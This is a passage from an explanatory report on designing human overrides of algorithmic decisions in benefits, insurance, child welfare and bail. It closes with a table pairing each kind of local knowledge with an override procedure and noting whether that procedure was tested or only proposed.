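The notice to Mrs Adler should give both results and the reason for the change. She can then correct the agency if her daughter decides to stay, or appeal if the supervisor refuses.

### Which design suits which kind of knowledge

| Local knowledge | Suitable design | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
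| A checkable fact that is not on the form, such as the daughter's move | The assessor states the fact and its effect, and a supervisor confirms it within days | Experiments on forecasts support asking for the effect. The approval rule and deadline are proposals. |
| The same missing fact in many claims | A new question or a changed rule | Proposal |
| A local price, such as roofing costs after a storm | The adjuster overrides alone up to a limit, and the insurer compares the result with the invoice | Experiments support adjusting only for what the software lacks. The limit is a proposal. |
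| Data that the software has lost or garbled | Staff can see the original records and correct the input | In Allegheny County, staff with access to the records often departed from wrong scores. No trial compared them with staff who lacked it. |
| A trained impression, such as suspected confusion | A further test or second visit, then a panel if doubt remains | Researchers have tested whether doctors' judgements add information. The procedure is a proposal. |
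| A forecast of how the claimant will fare | An early reassessment instead of an override | Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Early reassessment is a proposal. |
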